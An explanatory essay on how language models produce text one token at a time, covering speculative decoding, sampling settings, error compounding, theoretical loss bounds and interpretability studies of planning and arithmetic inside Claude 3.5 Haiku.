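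Google was processing more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month across all its products by May 2026, or about 1.2 billion a second, according to Spider's Web's *Google pokazał swoją potęgę* (2026). A year earlier, it was processing 480 trillion a month. The part of this traffic that comes from outside developers has kept growing, and is now 32 billion tokens a minute, or about 530 million a second, according to AdExchanger's *Google Earned More Than $100 Billion In Ad Revenue Last Quarter*. One new model, Gemini 4 Neon, averaged more than 80 million tokens a second over its first two weeks, based on the total in NDTV Profit's *Gemini Usage Hits All-Time High, Gemini 4 Neon Crosses 100 Trillion Tokens*. For the whole of China, the daily figure in TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) works out to almost 6 billion tokens a second.

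These totals overstate the number of predictions, probably by a lot. They count tokens that models read as well as tokens they write, and when a model reads a prompt, the program needs only the prediction after the last token. Much of the reading is also repeated, because AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, reread the earlier text at every step. Inc. Russia reports that this rereading makes up more than 85 percent of agents' tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* argues that Google's total, which probably includes images, video and audio, mainly measures computing effort and is a poor measure of how much people use the products.

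### Why speed alone could not find the text

No language model is fast enough to find good answers by trying out texts until one works. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000 choices for each position, so a text of 100 tokens (a short paragraph) has 100,000^100, or 10^500, possible versions. A computer that had tested a trillion trillion texts every second since the Big Bang, about 4 × 10^17 seconds ago, would have covered about 4 × 10^41 of them, a negligible fraction. With Trinity Large's vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, the number of possible texts is about 10^530.

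Blind search is impractical even for much shorter texts. There are 10^25 sequences of five tokens, and testing 1.2 billion of them a second would take more than 260 million years. DeepSeek-V3 made fewer predictions in its pretraining than there are sequences of three tokens. A blind search would also need a way to recognize a good text.

A trained model avoids the search by making almost all of these texts extremely improbable. Zhong and colleagues measured a loss of 2.56 nats per token on Reddit stories, which gives a typical stretch of 100 tokens a probability of about 1 in 10^111. The probability is this low because a story can continue in so many ways, but it is about 10^389 times what it would be if each token were picked at random from a vocabulary of 100,000. Running the model faster would not change these probabilities, so the improvement comes entirely from its predictions.

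Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is a better example of a machine that relied on speed. It examined about 200 million positions a second, or 3.7 million in the time GPT-6 Astra takes to write one token. It followed possible moves and replies, evaluated the resulting positions by features such as the pieces left and the safety of the king, and chose the move that held up best against strong replies. Faster chips made it a stronger player by letting it search more moves ahead in the time it had. It also needed a good way of evaluating positions, because a bad one would have led to bad moves at any speed.

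A language model ordinarily writes by running the network, drawing a token and repeating. It doesn't compare millions of possible continuations, so a faster chip delivers text of the same quality sooner, and OpenAI can sell the same model at several speeds. If speed produced the intelligence, Ultrafast customers would get a smarter model, but Er promises only that quality doesn't fall.

When there is a deadline, a faster model can make up for some lack of ability by writing a longer answer, or several answers from which a program can pick the best. Gwern's *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* speculates that ten fast copies of a small model, with another to pick the winner, could match a model about ten times larger. It also compares this to robotics, where a crude mechanical hand can do surprising things if its controller reacts within milliseconds. In both cases, speed only helps if there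 is a way to tell good results from bad ones.

### When a program really does guess and check

In *speculative decoding*, a small, fast model (the *drafter*) does guess the next few tokens, and the large model then checks them all in one forward pass. The large model can process every position at once, as it does in training, because the draft already exists as text. The check takes little more time than writing a single token, because when a model writes for one user, the chip spends most of its time fetching parameters from memory, and it can use the same parameters for several positions.

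The program can't simply keep a token whenever both models like it, because that would change how often each word appears. It compares their probabilities instead. Take the sentence "She poured the water into the", and suppose the two models make these predictions:

| Token | Drafter | Large model | Chance of keeping the token if drafted |
|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 60% | 40% | 2 in 3 |
| pot | 20% | 30% | always |
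| sink | 10% | 20% | always |
| sea | 10% | 10% | always |

The drafter proposes "cup" 60 percent of the time, but the large model gives it a probability of only 40 percent, so the program keeps it two times in three (40 divided by 60). The rejected third makes up 20 percent of all proposals. The program replaces these with "pot" and "sink", which the drafter proposes too rarely. Each is 10 percentage points short, so each gets half of the replacements, which brings them to 30 and 20 percent. The final probabilities are exactly those of the large model.

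After a rejection, the program discards the rest of the draft, since those tokens were chosen to follow the rejected one. If it keeps the whole draft, it gets one more token from the same forward pass, because the large model also predicts the token after the draft. In this example, the program keeps a drafted token 80 percent of the time. If that held at every position and the drafter wrote four tokens at a time, each run of the large model would produce about 3.4 tokens on average instead of one.

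The drafter doesn't have to be a separate model. DeepSeek-V3's extra prediction, one token further ahead, can serve as a draft. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes how Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super also drafts its own tokens this way to write faster. "Guess" is a fair word for a drafted token, which the program proposes with little computation and may reject. A poor drafter slows the writing because the program rejects more tokens, but the probability of every possible answer stays the same.

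## How one token at a time becomes a whole text

Speculative decoding changes how fast a text appears, but the text still comes from the ordinary loop of predicting, drawing a token, adding it to the text and repeating. The loop stops when the program draws a token that marks the end of the text, or when the text reaches a length limit. The loop never changes a token once it has been added, so each token stays in the input for all later predictions.

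### Temperature and top-p

The program can adjust a prediction before drawing a token from it. One way is to divide every score by a number called the *temperature* before applying softmax. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. Lower values exaggerate the differences in probability between tokens, and higher values reduce them. When the temperature is near zero, the program almost always takes the most probable token.

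*Top-p sampling*, which Ari Holtzman, Yejin Choi and colleagues proposed in 2019, removes unlikely tokens altogether. The program goes down the list from the most probable token, adding up probabilities until the total reaches a threshold, p. It discards all the remaining tokens and scales up the ones it kept so that they add up to 100 percent. For "She poured the water into the", the settings have these effects:

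| Token | Original prediction | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Top-p with p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 40% | 53% | 33% | 44% |
| pot | 30% | 30% | 28% | 33% |
| sink | 20% | 13% | 23% | 22% |
| sea | 10% | 3% | 16% | 0% |

The cutoff matters more with a real vocabulary, where tens of thousands of tokens make no sense at any given point. Each has a tiny probability, but if their probabilities add up to 1 percent at each step, a program that draws 100 tokens has a 63 percent chance of picking at least one of them. The number of tokens that remain after the cutoff depends on the text. After "Once upon a", probably only "time" would remain, while hundreds might remain for the first word of a story.

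### Drawing tokens and drawing whole texts

Suppose a model writes texts of exactly three tokens. It starts with "She" 60 percent of the time and "They" 40 percent. "She" is always followed by "is", and "They" by "are". After "She is", the model gives "here" and "late" 50 percent each. After "They are", it gives "here" 90 percent and "late" 10 percent. Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives the probability of each text:

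| Text | Steps | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| She is here | 0.6 × 1 × 0.5 | 30% |
| She is late | 0.6 × 1 × 0.5 | 30% |
| They are here | 0.4 × 1 × 0.9 | 36% |
| They are late | 0.4 × 1 × 0.1 | 4% |

If we wrote whole texts on 100 slips of paper in these proportions and put them in a bag, drawing one slip would produce each text exactly as often as drawing three tokens in turn. We can also work out the probabilities at each step by counting slips. For example, 60 of them begin with "She", and half of those end with "here".

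The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. This is the *chain rule* of probability, written p(x1…xn) = ∏ p(xi | earlier tokens) for a text of n tokens. The rule holds for any distribution over texts, so writing one token at a time doesn't restrict which texts a program can produce, or how often, as long as it can compute the right probabilities.

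The dependence on earlier tokens is essential. If the program made a series of unrelated guesses, drawing each word only according to its overall frequency, 48 percent of its texts would begin with "She are" or "They is".

The same rule applies to training. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so a model's losses over a document add up to the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the whole document. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) uses this to show that minimizing the next-token loss is the same as maximizing the probability of whole documents. In this sense, the training objective takes the whole text into account as much as one that scores complete texts. Whether a network also plans later words in advance is a separate question about what it computes.

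Temperature and top-p break the equivalence because they change the probabilities at every step. A program that always took the most probable token would start with "She" and produce a text with a probability of 30 percent. It would miss "They are here", the most probable text.

### Brackets and forbidden tokens

Computer formats show clearly how one token affects later ones. JSON, a common format for exchanging data between programs, uses braces for records and square brackets for lists. Suppose a model is writing `{"city": "Paris", "tags": ["capital"]}`. Apart from spaces and line breaks, only a few symbols can come next at most points:

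| Text so far | What valid JSON allows next |
|---|---|
| `{` | a quotation mark or `}` |
| `{"city"` | a colon |
| `{"city": "Paris", "tags": [` | a value or `]` |
| `{"city": "Paris", "tags": ["capital"` | a comma or `]` |
| `{"city": "Paris", "tags": ["capital"]` | a comma or `}` |

After `"capital"`, a closing brace would be an error even though a brace is open, because the square bracket has to close first. In a long list, the opening bracket might be hundreds of tokens back, but it is still part of the input, so a network that has learned the format can give `]` a high probability and `}` a very low one. The model may have opened the bracket by chance, since it could have written a single tag instead of a list, but once the bracket is open, the text has to close it. Similarly, an opening quotation mark in a novel usually has to be followed by a closing one.

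Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so the loop will occasionally draw an invalid one. *Constrained decoding* prevents this with a second program that tracks the format's grammar, sets the probability of every invalid token to zero before each draw, and scales up the rest. If the model gives `]` 90 percent, a comma 8 percent and `}` 2 percent, and only `}` is invalid, the program removes it and leaves the other two at about 92 and 8 percent. The result will be valid JSON unless the text hits the length limit, but it may still contain the wrong city.

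Constrained decoding, which forbids invalid tokens one at a time, also produces a different mix of texts than generating freely and discarding the invalid ones. Suppose a model begins with `[` or `{` equally often, and would go on to finish a valid text nine times in ten after `[` but only once in ten after `{`. If we let it write freely and discarded the failures, 90 percent of the remaining texts would begin with `[`. Constrained decoding allows both symbols at the start, so half of its texts begin with `{`. It then has to force most of those into continuations to which the model assigned low probability, which can make the content worse.

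### The objection that errors compound

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in a 2023 post that mistakes must accumulate because the loop never takes a token back. The Scrapbox wiki page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* quotes the post. By his reasoning, if each token has probability e of leaving the "tree" of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1−e)^n. LeCun concludes that training can make e smaller but can't eliminate the problem, and that the solution is to stop making language models autoregressive.

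| Error rate per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

With e = 0.01 and n = 1,000, about one answer in 23,000 would be correct. In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) calculates that the chance of a correct answer would halve about every 70 tokens at an error rate of 1 percent, and about every 700 at 0.1 percent.

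LeCun still holds this view. PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar* reports a talk from September 2025, and Brown University (2026) reports another in which he treated language models as essentially a dead end. Some researchers who work on autoregressive models share his worry. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) argues that a model can't undo an early error, so the error may spread through the rest of its reasoning.

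Nobody disputes the algebra, but Miranda lists three assumptions behind it: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and no error can be repaired. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to Sawtell-Rickson's *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025).

The share of error-free answers depends heavily on whether the errors are independent. Suppose answers of 1,000 tokens contain ten wrong tokens on average, an error rate of 1 percent. If the errors are independent, almost every answer contains at least one. But if one answer in ten contains 100 wrong tokens and the rest contain none, the error rate is the same and 90 percent of the answers are correct.

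Errors seem to cluster. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) describes how two language models multiplied numbers. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two factors, so it should be easy to predict, yet the models failed at it when they wrote out the whole product. They became more accurate and more confident when given the correct earlier digits. The paper suggests that wrong digits may lead a model to continue as if its task were to produce wrong output.

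Such dependence can also make errors more likely than LeCun's formula implies. In a simple model from *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), every earlier error raises the risk of later ones, so the risk grows by a constant factor at each step. If it starts at 1 percent and grows by a hundredth of its value per step, it reaches 2.7 percent by step 100. The paper offers the model as an intuition and doesn't fit it to data.

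The error rate also varies from token to token. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that only a small share of tokens, about 9 percent in one measurement, really depends on distant context. Grammar and nearby words largely determine the rest. If k of an answer's n tokens are these *key tokens*, its chance of being correct is roughly (1−e_key)^k × (1−e_non)^(n−k), where e_key is the error rate of the key tokens and e_non, the error rate of the others, is close to zero.

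This alone doesn't make long answers more likely to be correct. Suppose 90 of 1,000 tokens are key tokens and account for all ten expected errors. Each key token then has an error rate of 11 percent, and the chance of a flawless answer is even lower than under LeCun's formula. That chance improves only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. If the number stopped growing at 20, with an error rate of 1 percent each, about 82 percent of answers would be correct at any length. Arbuzov and colleagues suppose that something like this happens, because even a book depends on a limited number of critical decisions. However, they also describe the share of key tokens as stable. In that case, the number of key tokens would grow in proportion to the text, and the chance of a correct answer would still fall exponentially. They acknowledge that they haven't fitted their formula to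 measurements.

The assumption that errors are permanent is the weakest of the three. A token leaves the tree of correct answers only if no correct answer is possible after it. A false statement in the middle of a calculation doesn't rule out a correct answer if the model can still write "that's wrong" and continue. A comment in the discussion *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed* makes this point about written reasoning. The e in LeCun's formula could therefore be far smaller than the rate at which a model writes something false.

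Miranda suggests comparing the formula with one in which a text can go off track and recover. Suppose each token has a 1 percent chance of taking an on-track text off track and a 10 percent chance of bringing an off-track text back. The probability of being on track then falls to 91 percent and stays there, however long the text becomes. Miranda leaves open which formula fits real systems better, and expects the answer to depend on whether a checker, such as Lean, helps the model detect its errors.

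A model also can't always correct its errors. If it may output only the digits of a product, it can't cross one out, and an AI agent that has deleted the wrong file can't restore it by admitting the mistake. Still, long texts without a fatal error exist. Lean would have rejected Claude and Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis if any step had been invalid. The proof refutes the claim that an autoregressive model can't contribute to a very long and entirely correct text, but it doesn't show how reliable one uninterrupted run would be, because people and programs may have caught many errors along the way.

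### What a low loss guarantees

Cao and Vempala start with a model that has a low next-token loss and ask how well it can write the next k tokens.

The main tool is the *k-token distinguisher*, a test that takes a text up to some point, plus the next k tokens, and outputs 0 or 1. For example, a test might output 1 if any bracket in the next 20 tokens closes in the wrong order. To apply it, we stop at each position in a real document and let the model continue from there. The test's *advantage* is how much more often it outputs 1 for the model's continuations than for the real ones. If real documents never contain misplaced brackets but 10 percent of the model's continuations do, the advantage is 0.10.

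Any test with an advantage can be used to improve the model. The improved model multiplies the probability of every 20-token continuation that the test flags by e^(−0.10), or about 0.905, then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The total probability of the flagged continuations falls from 10 percent to about 9.1 percent, and every other continuation becomes about 1 percent more likely. Real text contains only unflagged continuations, so the loss on real text falls by about 0.0096 nats per 20-token block. Cao and Vempala prove that the reduction per block is always at least a quarter of the squared advantage, which is 0.0025 here. Because windows of k tokens overlap, their construction divides the document into consecutive blocks, starting at whichever of the k possible positions gives the test its largest advantage. The chain rule then converts the new probabilities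 back into next-token predictions.

It follows that a model whose loss can't be reduced has no detectable flaw of this kind, and we can show this without knowing what the tests are. Suppose we train a network to the lowest loss possible for its size, then do the same with a slightly larger network, and the loss falls by less than ε²/4k per token. Then no small test has an advantage above ε, because building such a test into the first network would have produced a network of the second size with a loss at least ε²/4k lower per token.

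The loss starts no higher than log |Σ|, where |Σ| is the vocabulary size, and can't go below zero, so at most 4k log |Σ| / ε² increases in size can reduce it by that much. Cao and Vempala choose the starting size at random from a range of ten times that many sizes, which gives at least a 90 percent chance that training just two networks is enough.

They prove that, with at least that probability, the resulting model is *ε-indistinguishable* from the training text, meaning that no test a network of up to ℓ nodes can carry out has an advantage greater than ε. For a small, fixed vocabulary, the model needs on the order of (k²/ε⁴) × (ℓ + k) nodes. Doubling k makes this number at most eight times larger, and halving ε makes it 16 times larger. The length of the document doesn't appear in the formula. They prove in a second theorem that the numbers stored in the nodes don't have to become enormous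 either.

Correcting the probabilities takes a lot of computing time because the model has to go through every possible continuation of k tokens, and each further correction multiplies the work. The bound on the number of steps per token is proportional to (k·2^k)^O(k/ε²). With a vocabulary of two tokens, k = 10 and ε = 0.1, this comes to about 10^4,010, even if the unspecified constant in the exponent is only 1. This is an upper limit, and Cao and Vempala expect that some kinds of text allow much faster methods.

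The theorem's assumptions also differ from how today's chatbots are built and trained. It applies to *recurrent networks*, which read a text in order and carry a working memory of fixed size from token to token, whereas chatbots generally run on transformers, which can look back at all the earlier tokens. It assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss for a network of a given size, while real training only moves the parameters toward lower loss and may not reach the minimum. That loss is an average over all the text that could occur, and Cao and Vempala leave open how many sample documents a developer would need.

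Cao and Vempala present the result as an answer to the problem of accumulating errors, because the guarantee doesn't weaken as documents get longer. However, every test starts with real text and covers only the model's next k tokens, so errors can accumulate over at most k tokens. By contrast, a chatbot writing a long answer soon depends mostly on its own earlier output.

A simpler bound in the same paper applies to any architecture. If a model's loss is δ nats per token above the lowest possible, no test that reads k tokens, whatever the test's size, has an advantage greater than the square root of kδ/2. With an excess of 0.001 nats, the limit is 0.10 for tests that read 20 tokens. For tests that read 2,000 tokens it is 1, which rules out nothing. Tiny differences in loss can therefore matter a lot over long stretches of text.

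### A text that is easy to write and hard to continue

The chain rule guarantees that the right next-token probabilities exist, but computing them may be impractical. Cao and Vempala illustrate this with sentences that give the prime factors of a number, such as "The prime factors of 10,403 are 101 and 103". A program that can work in any order can pick two primes, multiply them and fill in the sentence. This is fast even for primes with hundreds of digits, because computers can quickly test whether a number is prime. A model that writes from left to right already has 10,403 in the sentence when it gets to the factors, so it has to factor that number.

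The example works only if factoring is hard. Cao and Vempala assume that no algorithm whose running time grows moderately with the number of digits (*polynomial time*) can factor more than 1 percent of the products of two large random primes. RSA, a widely used encryption system, also depends on factoring being hard, which was in some doubt in late 2026. On November 24, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he had heard rumors of a polynomial-time factoring algorithm at OpenAI or Anthropic. He later struck out the comment and asked people not to treat it as confirmation, according to *OpenAI и Anthropic заподозрили во взломе RSA* (2026).

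The published results don't include such an algorithm. Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026) reports that on November 25 Google released a proof by its AI system Cogentic that improved a 1992 guarantee on how long factoring takes. The new guarantee is still far from polynomial and, judging by the main terms of the two formulas, beats the old one only for numbers with more than ten trillion digits. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) explains that Anthropic's November 30 papers concern different mathematical problems and leave RSA intact.

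On December 2, US agencies warned that AI companies had made further discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. IBTimes UK's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and AI Firms Issue Joint Statement Backing Post-Quantum Encryption* notes that the companies' statement didn't identify the affected systems. Google and Mozilla responded by moving away from P-256, an elliptic-curve standard, according to CNA's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning*. Google's own certificate service now issues RSA certificates by default, according to Infobae's *Chrome mostrará advertencia en páginas web con ciertos certificados de seguridad* (2026), which suggests that Google doesn't expect factoring to become easy soon. It is therefore still reasonable to assume that factoring is hard for ordinary computers, though nobody has proved it.

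If it holds, it also explains why Cao and Vempala's theorem allows so much computing time. A small test can check the factors by multiplying them and confirming that they are prime, so the theorem guarantees a model that passes this test. That model would have to factor the number before writing the answer, which no known method can do quickly for large numbers. The difficulty comes from the order of the sentence, because if the factors came first, as in "101 times 103 is 10,403", the model would only have to choose two primes and multiply them.

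## What a model computes before it predicts

Predicting the next token can require working something out first. Factoring a number is an extreme case, but milder ones are common, such as finding a rhyme to end a line of verse or calculating a sum before writing its first digit. Researchers examine a network's internal computations to find out whether it does this work or recalls an answer from its training text.

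### Reading a network and altering it

At each position in a text, a network has a long list of numbers, called *activations*, which change from layer to layer. In each layer, a step called *attention* brings in information from earlier positions, and a second step processes the result. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, because the network represents more concepts than it has numbers. Researchers therefore train a second network to break the activations down into *features*, which are patterns, only a few of which are active at once. They label each feature by looking at the passages that activate it.

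Reading a model's features shows which information is present, but the rest of the network may not use it. Researchers get stronger evidence that it does by changing a feature during a forward pass and checking whether the output changes as they expected.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines the internal features of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The researchers inferred from its features that it got there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, while also using a more direct shortcut. When they suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, Haiku answered "Sacramento", which a memorized link between "Dallas" and "Austin" can't explain.

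### A rhyme chosen before the line

When Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line had begun. Haiku then wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected it to select words that made sense until the end of the line and only then select one that rhymed.

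When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Haiku wrote a different line that ended naturally in "habit". They also suppressed the features for both words and activated a feature for "green" from another poem. This changed the likely last word only when they did it at the line break. Later forward passes can use attention to read the activations at the line break, so a word chosen there can influence the rest of the line.

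The influence began well before the last word. The "rabbit" features helped to make "like" probable by activating other features associated with comparisons.

In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers activated the feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and 70 percent of the resulting lines ended in the chosen word. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", Haiku had written a line ending in "night". With "green" activated, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but doesn't rhyme. In another poem, activating "rabbit" produced a line ending in "a timid hare", so the feature may represent the animal as well as the word.

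This is good evidence that a network can represent a later word and use it to choose earlier ones, which is what "planning" means here. It doesn't show how often this happens. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Haiku may have written the others without planning, or the method may have missed the plan.

### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku correctly adds 36 and 59 using two sets of features that work in parallel. One set estimates that a number near 36 plus a number near 60 comes to about 92. The other finds the last digit exactly, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

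The network therefore combines memory with calculation. It seems to have memorized the sums of single digits, as many people have, but it must use both sets of features to produce the answer.

When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, as taught in school. They had found no sign of this method in its features. Lindsey and colleagues explain that a model learns to describe arithmetic from the descriptions in its training text, and learns to do arithmetic separately. A model's explanation of how it reached an answer is therefore not reliable.

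The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in texts without an explicit sum. One was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the next token was the year. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the first volume, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The original feature was also active in a table of astronomical observations, where one observation had started at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes.

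An n-gram model would need separate counts for citations, tables and sums. Haiku uses some of the same features for all three, although Lindsey and colleagues don't yet know how it detects that a text requires addition.

### Counting characters to the end of a line

Source code, old emails and court rulings often have lines of a fixed maximum width. To predict where such a line breaks, a model has to work out whether the next word will fit. A person can see the margin, but a model receives only tokens, which don't come with a count of their letters.

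In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Haiku predicts line breaks. They wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku was predicting line breaks in the right places with high probability, whatever the width. In one passage wrapped at 50 characters, the line had reached 42 characters and the next word was "aluminum". The word needed ten characters, including the space before it and the period after it. Only eight were left, and Haiku gave a line break a probability of 79 percent.

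The network first estimates how many characters the line already contains. Several *attention heads*, units that collect information from earlier positions, count a typical token as about four characters and correct for longer and shorter ones. Heads in the next layer refine the estimate. The researchers fitted formulas to read the count from the activations, and the typical error was about five characters.

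They then averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95 percent of the variation among them. A straight line would have needed only one dimension, but it would have had to be extremely long to keep 150 counts clearly apart. Giving each count its own dimension would have taken 150 dimensions. The curve needs only a few, and it keeps neighboring counts close together but still distinguishable.

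The network represents the width of earlier lines on a similar curve and compares it with the current character count by rotating one of the curves. A simpler version would use two identical clock faces, one with its hand pointing to the current count and the other to the line width. If we turn the first clock forward by five characters, the hands point in the same direction whenever the line is five characters short of its limit, whatever the line width.

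Some attention heads rotate the curves in this way. Before the rotation, the directions for matching counts and widths had a similarity of at most about 0.25, on a scale where 1 means identical. Afterward, each count lined up almost perfectly with a slightly larger width. One head alone could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the network combines several heads that rotate the curve by different amounts.

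Finally, the network compares the space left on the line with the length of the likely next word. Features for "aluminum" are active at this point even though the next token is a line break, so the prediction of the line break depends on the word likely to follow it.

Gurnee and colleagues tested this account by altering the activations. Removing the six dimensions that hold the count sharply raised the loss for line breaks but hardly changed it for other tokens. Replacing the activations for 42 characters with the average for a different count could change whether Haiku predicted a line break.

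They also used the account to find a new kind of error, which makes it more convincing than if it only fit what they already knew. Some of the heads that attend to the previous line break also attend to "@@", which marks the start of a section in records of changes to source code. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the passage about aluminum without changing the length of the line, it drew the heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 character pairs they tested had a much smaller effect, and many of the disruptive ones also come from code.

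A line break is a token, so predicting one is literally next-token prediction. Astral Codex Ten cites the study to support its distinction between a training process and its product, and the evidence fits, at least for line breaks. Haiku predicts them by estimating and comparing lengths rather than by looking up how often a line break follows the last word.

### How much the tracing leaves out

The studies of rhyme and addition were selected from cases where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues report that it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in the published cases it captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. A network may therefore have a plan that the method fails to find.

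*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that traces a model's computation through a substitute for parts of the network. In a small 18-layer model, the substitute's most probable next token matched the original model's in about half of the test cases, which left out tokens that the original predicted wrongly or with high confidence. To study a particular prompt, the researchers add correction terms that make up the difference, but nobody can interpret those terms. Their diagrams also show what information moves between positions, but not why attention selected it. Cutting a diagram to about a tenth of its original number of parts makes it readable, but reduces the behavior it explains by another 20 percent.

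Researchers can check the substitute by altering the original network, but they sometimes have to push features far beyond their usual levels. To make Haiku give synonyms instead of antonyms, Lindsey and colleagues used six times the normal activation. Such tests show that the features can control the output, but they are weaker evidence of how much the features normally contribute.

The line-break study explains attention in more detail, but it doesn't cover how Haiku determines the line width when earlier lines differ in length, or how it handles words made up of several tokens. Outsiders can't inspect Haiku's parameters, but they can apply the method to open models. Neuronpedia, an online platform for this kind of research, describes replications and extensions by researchers from several organizations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI.

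### Why training on one token rewards preparation

Training on the next token can teach a network to represent the word at the end of a line before reaching it. Each loss concerns only one token, but the corrections it produces also change what the network computes at earlier tokens.

Suppose the couplet about the rabbit appears in a training text. When the network predicts "rabbit", it uses attention to read activations from earlier positions, including the line break, so the loss on "rabbit" depends partly on what the network computed at the line break. Backpropagation through attention therefore adjusts the parameters to make those activations more useful for predicting "rabbit", even if they don't help predict "His", the first word of the line.

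For a text with n predictions, let L_j be the loss on prediction j, and let h be the activations at position i. The gradient for h is then

∂L_i/∂h + ∂L_(i+1)/∂h + … + ∂L_n/∂h.

Only the first term concerns the next token. All the others reward preparation for later ones.

That doesn't show how much a network learns to prepare for later tokens, because information that helps with the next token may also help later. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) names the two possibilities. In *pre-caching*, the network computes something for later use even if it is irrelevant to the next token. In *breadcrumbs*, the network computes what it needs for the next token, and the same information also helps at later positions.

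To separate the two, Wu and colleagues trained some models without the later terms of the gradient, a method they called *myopic training*. They first used an artificial task in which some answers required a complicated function of each of the last ten numbers. A small network did the task almost perfectly if it could calculate the function for each number as it arrived and store the result. With myopic training, it did only a little better than a model that always answered zero.

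The result was different on ordinary text, where a small GPT-2 model had a loss of 3.28 nats per token with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that couldn't read anything from earlier positions had a loss of 5.33, so the model kept most of the benefit of earlier text without pre-caching. In another family of models, the largest of which had 2.8 billion parameters, the gap between normal and myopic training grew with model size. Wu and colleagues concluded in 2024 that small models mostly leave breadcrumbs and that pre-caching becomes more important in larger ones.

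*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) complicates this conclusion. It adds a third source of such features. A network uses the same parameters at every position, so a feature learned because it helps at one position can also appear at others where it has no immediate use. The paper also reports a larger role for pre-caching in tiny models trained on children's stories, where blocking it raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29. The models could still handle simple grammar without pre-caching, so they seem to have needed it for something more complex.

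In Gemma 2, a much larger model from Google, the features that most influenced later predictions were less useful for forecasting upcoming tokens than the features that mainly influenced the next prediction. Rofin and colleagues consider this strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

This result is compatible with the rhyme study, because Rofin and colleagues looked for general patterns in ordinary text, up to five tokens ahead, whereas a rhyming couplet is easier to write if the ending is chosen early. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) also found that how far ahead models prepare depends on the task. Models trained on text from an artificial grammar prepared mainly for the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths prepared further ahead. Since Anthropic trained Haiku further after pretraining, the rhyme study doesn't show at which stage Haiku learned to plan.

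### How many steps fit into one forward pass

A model can plan for a distant word in only a few steps. "Rabbit" comes at the end of the line, but the model mainly has to find a word that rhymes with "grab it" and fits with the carrot. A network has more difficulty carrying out a long chain of steps when each depends on the one before.

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, measured how long such a chain can be when a model has to answer immediately, without writing out a *chain of thought*. They used puzzles in which several paths of equal length lead away from a central point. Each point has a random number, and the model sees the connections in a shuffled list. For example:

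14–2, 5–12, 7–3, 9–14, 12–7, 5–9.

The model has to name the first point on the path from the center, 5, to the destination, 2. The solution is to work backward in three steps, from 2 to 14, then to 9, then to the center, so the answer is 9. The two points next to the center look equally promising, so a model that can't trace the path can only guess between them.

Xu and colleagues trained each model on puzzles of a single length and scored only the final answer. They couldn't train GPT-5.4, so they put solved examples in its prompt and turned off its hidden reasoning.

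| Model | Preparation for the task | Most steps solved |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, 1.6 million parameters | trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | further training | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | further training | 4 |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion | further training | 4 |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion | further training | 5 |
| GPT-4o | further training | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | examples in the prompt | 7 |

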